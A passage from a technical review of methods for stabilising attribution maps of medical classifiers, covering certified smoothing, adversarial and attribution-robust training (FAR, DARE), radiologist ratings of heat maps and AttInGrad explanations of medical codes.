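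An explanation can be both robust and plausible and still misrepresent what the network uses. A method that always traced the lung edge would give steady maps that radiologists found convincing, while the network still relied on the drain. To discover this, the hospital would have to test the network itself, for example by digitally removing the drain and checking whether the prediction changes.

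## Training and smoothing for stable explanations

Developers can make explanations more stable without changing the classifier, usually by averaging attribution maps over noisy copies of the input. They can also change the classifier so that its gradients differ less between similar inputs, by using smoother activation functions, training on adversarial examples, or directly penalizing changes in the attribution map.

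### Averaging, and what it can guarantee

SmoothGrad is the best-known averaging method, but a targeted attack on chest radiographs changed its maps almost as much as those of the simple gradient. Even if a method withstood one attack, a better attack might succeed. A certificate is stronger evidence of stability because it is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the explanation by more than a stated amount.

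*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) proves such a limit for maps averaged over all inputs within a distance $r$ of the original. Distance here means the overall length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2$, not the largest change to a single pixel. The original and the altered image each sit at the centre of a ball of radius $r$. If the images are close, the balls mostly overlap, so the two averages have most of their maps in common. Suppose the overlap is a share $p$ of each ball, and no map in either ball has a length greater than $M$. The averaged maps $\bar\Phi$ then satisfy

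$$\|\bar\Phi(\tilde x) - \bar\Phi(x)\| \le 2(1-p)M$$

because only the maps outside the overlap can differ. The paper turns this kind of overlap into a lower bound on cosine similarity. The bound improves as $r$ grows, and becomes trivial once the perturbation is longer than $2r$, where the balls no longer touch.

For images, the useful limit is far below $2r$, because the overlap between two balls shrinks quickly with distance in a high-dimensional space. With 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation only $0.006r$ long removes half the overlap. If the averaging noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the brightness range at each pixel, that length is about 0.13. Changing every pixel by two grey levels gives a perturbation of length 1.76, at which the balls barely overlap and the certificate guarantees nothing useful.

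*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies pixels one at a time. It treats the map as a segmentation, with a label such as "important" or "unimportant" for each pixel, and takes the most common label over many noisy copies of the image. With two labels, the standard formula for randomised smoothing guarantees a pixel's label against any perturbation shorter than

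$$R = \sigma\, z_p$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and $z_p$ is the matching quantile of the normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.23. An attacker could spend that length on changing one pixel by 59 grey levels, or every pixel by about a quarter of a grey level. To cover two grey levels at every pixel, $\sigma$ would have to be about 0.76, and the explanation would then describe how the network behaves on images that are mostly noise.

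Real maps may be much more stable than these worst-case limits suggest. However, a certificate covers only the averaged map and measures only its stability, so even a blank map would have a perfect certificate.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead. For each training example, the program searches for the perturbation that increases the classification error most, then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error:

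$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is for the correct label $y$. The objective has no attribution term, but it can still stabilise attributions because a network whose output changes little near a training example often has flatter slopes there.

FAR, a "framework for attributional robustness", puts the attribution map into the objective. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, offer two versions. The first, AAT, adds a penalty for the largest change in the map to the ordinary loss:

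$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big\{ \ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{\tilde x} \, d\big(\Phi(\tilde x), \Phi(x)\big) \Big\}$$

The second, AdvAAT, searches for an altered input that both raises the loss and changes the map:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\tilde x} \Big\{ \ell(\tilde x,y) + \lambda \, d\big(\Phi(\tilde x), \Phi(x)\big) \Big\}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of a change in the map relative to a classification error. With $\lambda = 0$, AdvAAT is ordinary adversarial training. The researchers used integrated gradients for $\Phi$ and based the distance $d$ on Pearson correlation, because the search uses derivatives and rank correlations have no useful derivatives.

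They tested both versions on everyday images. These are the results on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The last column gives the overlap between the 300 highest-scoring pixels before an attack on the map and the 300 highest-scoring pixels after it.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-300 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 80.0% | 68.2% | 0.81 |
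| AAT | 88.4% | 0.02% | 0.91 |
| AdvAAT | 80.2% | 61.1% | 0.90 |

AAT kept nearly all the accuracy and produced very stable heat maps, yet an attacker could still change almost every prediction. A stable heat map is therefore not evidence that the prediction is hard to manipulate. On CIFAR-10, however, AAT reduced accuracy from 89.9% to 73.7%.

The attack on the maps was also fairly weak. It took seven steps, compared with 300 in Ghorbani and colleagues' original experiments, and used the same settings in training and testing. Ivankay and colleagues found that the measured overlap depended considerably on how closely the attack approximated the ReLU's second derivatives. If the approximation is poor, the attack fails to find damaging perturbations, and a fragile network looks robust.

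### DARE's training results

Ivankay and colleagues later adapted FAR to biomedical text, using the DARE attack to find the worst word replacements. This version has two weighting constants, both between 0 and 1. The first, $\gamma$, controls the search for an altered text:

$$s_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde s} \Big\{ (1-\gamma)\, \ell(\tilde s) + \gamma\, d\big(\Phi(\tilde s), \Phi(s)\big) \Big\}$$

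The second, $\delta$ (no longer a perturbation here), controls what the network learns from that text:

$$\min_\theta \sum_s \Big\{ (1-\delta)\, \ell(s_{\text{adv}}) + \delta\, d\big(\Phi(s_{\text{adv}}), \Phi(s)\big) \Big\}$$

For the cancer abstracts, both constants were 0.85, which gives the attribution distance nearly six times the weight of the classification loss. For the drug reviews, the paper lists $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 0.7$. With $\gamma = 0$, the search would ignore attributions, but the paper labels this setting AAT, whose search uses only attributions, so one of the two entries is probably a misprint.

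The table shows the cosine similarity of integrated gradients maps before and after a DARE attack, and the F1 score on unaltered texts.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, similarity | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cancer abstracts, F1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Drug reviews, similarity | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, F1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
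| Discharge summaries, similarity | 0.00 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Discharge summaries, F1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | not reported |

FAR made the maps much more stable on both datasets with reported results. It also helped explanation methods that the training had not targeted. On drug reviews, for example, DeepLIFT's similarity rose from 0.25 to 0.77.

FAR training made the classifier less accurate on the cancer abstracts. Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.62 while recall hardly changed, so the FAR classifier assigned too many hallmarks of cancer. The word replacements used in training may be partly responsible for this. Some of them change which hallmark an abstract describes, but the training keeps the original labels and penalises any change in the attribution map. This could train the network to ignore distinctions it needs. Training on true synonyms would show whether the loss of precision is avoidable.

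Adversarial training did not make integrated gradients maps more stable on discharge summaries, the closest of the three datasets to hospital practice. Map similarity stayed at 0.0. The robustness constant improved from 2.8 to 2.5 only because the attacked texts were slightly further from the originals in meaning, with a similarity of 0.80 instead of 0.82. Ivankay and colleagues do not explain the missing FAR result, but they mention that FAR needs a lot of GPU memory, which is a likely obstacle with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens.

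The researchers also tested FAR against the attack used in its training. Training and testing used the same language models for replacements, number of candidates per word, limit on changed words and measure of distance between maps. Adversarial training used a different search but the same language models and limits. The results therefore show that the networks learned to resist DARE, but not whether they would resist a stronger attack.

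These networks gained stability against one attack. The researchers ran no other test of faithfulness and did not ask clinicians to judge the maps.

### Maps that radiologists preferred

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, measured plausibility instead. They trained ResNet-50 networks on chest radiographs, knee MRI and lung CT, with a perturbation budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. Six radiologists then rated gradient maps for 100 images of each type on a scale from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous relation).

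Some of the networks used dual batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer rescales a network's internal values to a standard mean and spread. Adversarial training normally passes original and perturbed images through the same batch normalisation layers. The dual version uses a separate set of these layers for each type of image and shares all other weights.

| Mean rating | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, dual normalisation |
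|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement was large, but the maps were still mediocre. On the radiologists' scale, 2 means a doubtful, moderate match with the disease and 3 means a definite but partial one. Training on randomly perturbed images helped much less. In a separate test with one radiologist, maps from networks trained on two levels of random noise averaged 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training.

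All three networks in the comparison received the same kind of map, so the higher ratings come from changes in the networks, not from the explanation method. That is a reasonable hint that the adversarially trained networks relied more on the disease, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the highlighted pixels drove the predictions or whether the maps withstood an attack. Their maps also show the gradient of the loss, not of a class score. The loss depends on the correct label, so if the researchers used the true labels, the maps contain information that a hospital would not have for a new patient.

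Dual normalisation removed the loss of accuracy that adversarial training caused on the smaller datasets. On 22,433 radiographs from another institution, it performed close to the ordinary network but slightly worse on some findings, including an enlarged heart. It is unclear which set of layers a hospital should use. The layers for original images preserve accuracy, but the layers for perturbed images have the smoother loss surface, and the software cannot detect in advance whether someone has altered a scan.

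### Medical codes without annotated evidence

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) wanted explanations of medical codes that were both plausible and faithful. The best existing approach is expensive because it trains a network's attention weights to match passages that human coders have marked as evidence. The team tried to do without these markings by combining robust training with a new attribution method.

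They compared three kinds of robust training on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III:

- Input gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, $\ell + \lambda_1 \|\nabla_X \ell\|_2$, where $X$ stands for the word embeddings.
- Projected gradient descent is adversarial training with small changes to the embeddings.
- Token masking hides about 90% of the input and trains the network to give the same answer from what remains.

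The new method, AttInGrad, multiplies each token's attention weight by the size of its input-times-gradient score, so a token ranks highly only if both values are large. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent and averaged over ten training runs, for how well the explanations matched the marked evidence.

| Training | Attention | Input times gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| With marked evidence | 42.2 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
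| Ordinary | 36.6 | 31.6 | 41.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 37.7 | 33.0 | 41.2 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 33.1 | 41.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | 35.4 | 31.4 | 39.3 |

Nearly all the gain in plausibility came from AttInGrad. It raised the ordinary network's score from 36.6 to 41.5, close to the 42.2 for attention trained on marked evidence. Token masking then added 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs, and projected gradient descent made the result worse. Much of AttInGrad's advantage arises because attention often highlights punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. Just setting those tokens' scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2.

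The robust training was also very mild. The best setting for projected gradient descent let each embedding value change by at most 0.00001, so the "adversarial" texts were almost the same as the originals. This might explain why the F1 for the codes stayed at about 68% under every kind of training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about stronger adversarial training.

To test faithfulness, Edin and colleagues measured how much confidence the network lost when they masked the highest-ranked tokens (more is better) and the lowest-ranked ones (less is better). On the ordinary network, AttInGrad beat attention on both tests, scoring 0.86 against 0.82 for the highest-ranked tokens and 0.22 against 0.29 for the lowest-ranked. This is good evidence for AttInGrad, since both methods explained the same network.

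The loss from masking low-ranked tokens fell from 0.22 to 0.17 with gradient regularisation and to 0.18 with token masking, which suggests that robust training also helps. But these figures compare different networks, and a network trained on masked text will lose less confidence when a test masks some of it, however good the explanation is. Edin and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing networks with AOPC, yet their own scores are averages of much the same kind.

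*The Anatomy of Evidence* points out that the method still used annotated evidence to choose the threshold above which a token counts as part of the explanation. The paper also found that training on annotated evidence gave more exact matches, and recommends such training where exact matches matter.

Edin and colleagues used robust training but did not attack the explanations, so their study does not measure how stable the explanations are under small changes to the text.

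### Smoothing the feature maps

Adversarial training can also make one measure of stability worse. In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three sets of everyday images. They measured relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores, whereas relative representation stability uses the change in an internal layer. Lower values are better, and adversarial training raised the ratio on every dataset for both the simple gradient and integrated gradients.

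To counter this, the researchers added a smoothing block after the network's first block of layers. The block blurs each feature map $A$ with a small Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights $W$, and adds the result back:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A + W * G_\sigma(A)$$

These are the ratios for the simple gradient:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
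|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Smoothing recovered much of the loss on two datasets but almost none on CIFAR-10, and it never brought the ratio below that of the ordinary network. (Mean and median filters did so on ImageNette.)

A higher ratio can simply mean that the class scores changed less. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 60% and its class scores by 0.5, a ratio of 1.2. If the same perturbation changes a robust network's map by 40% and its scores by 0.2, the ratio is 2.0, even though the robust network's map changed less.

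The study's other test suggests that this is part of what happened. Bhusal and colleagues added random noise that left the predicted class unchanged and compared the maps by SSIM. By that measure, adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and smoothing improved them further. Adversarial training also made the maps change more for each unit of change in the output, but a doctor comparing two heat maps would mostly notice the stability under noise. The study therefore doesn't support a general warning that adversarial training makes explanations fragile.

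Both methods sharply reduced accuracy. On ImageNette it fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with smoothing. Deletion-style faithfulness scores stayed about the same or rose in most comparisons, though these comparisons are again between different networks.

In one study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated how much they agreed that a map gave a reason to trust the classification. Their agreement was 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks and 3.14 for smoothed ones, even though the smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on the study's two datasets.

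### A different classifier

Robust training produces a new model, so a stable explanation of that model does not vindicate the explanations of the old one. Suppose robust training replaced the kidney classifier, whose score is ten times the larger marker, with

$$S_{\text{new}}(x_1, x_2) = 5(x_1 + x_2)$$

The gradient is now (5, 5) for every patient, so the attribution can no longer jump from creatinine to cystatin C. It is also faithful to the new score. But a patient with values of 0.70 and 0.05, who scored 7 and was positive on the old classifier, scores 3.75 on the new one, below the threshold of 4. A doctor cannot use the new explanation to learn why the old classifier called this patient positive.

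A hospital that wants the stable explanations therefore has to use the new classifier's predictions too. It has to validate them even if overall accuracy is similar, because two classifiers with the same F1 score can be wrong about different patients. Averaged maps have a milder form of this problem, since they describe a smoothed version of the classifier that made the prediction.

Robust training may not remove shortcuts either. It discourages a network from relying on faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase. A chest drain is large and bright, so it stays visible when each pixel changes by one or two grey levels. A network that uses the drain to detect a collapsed lung could still do so after adversarial training, and its heat map would then highlight the drain more consistently than before.
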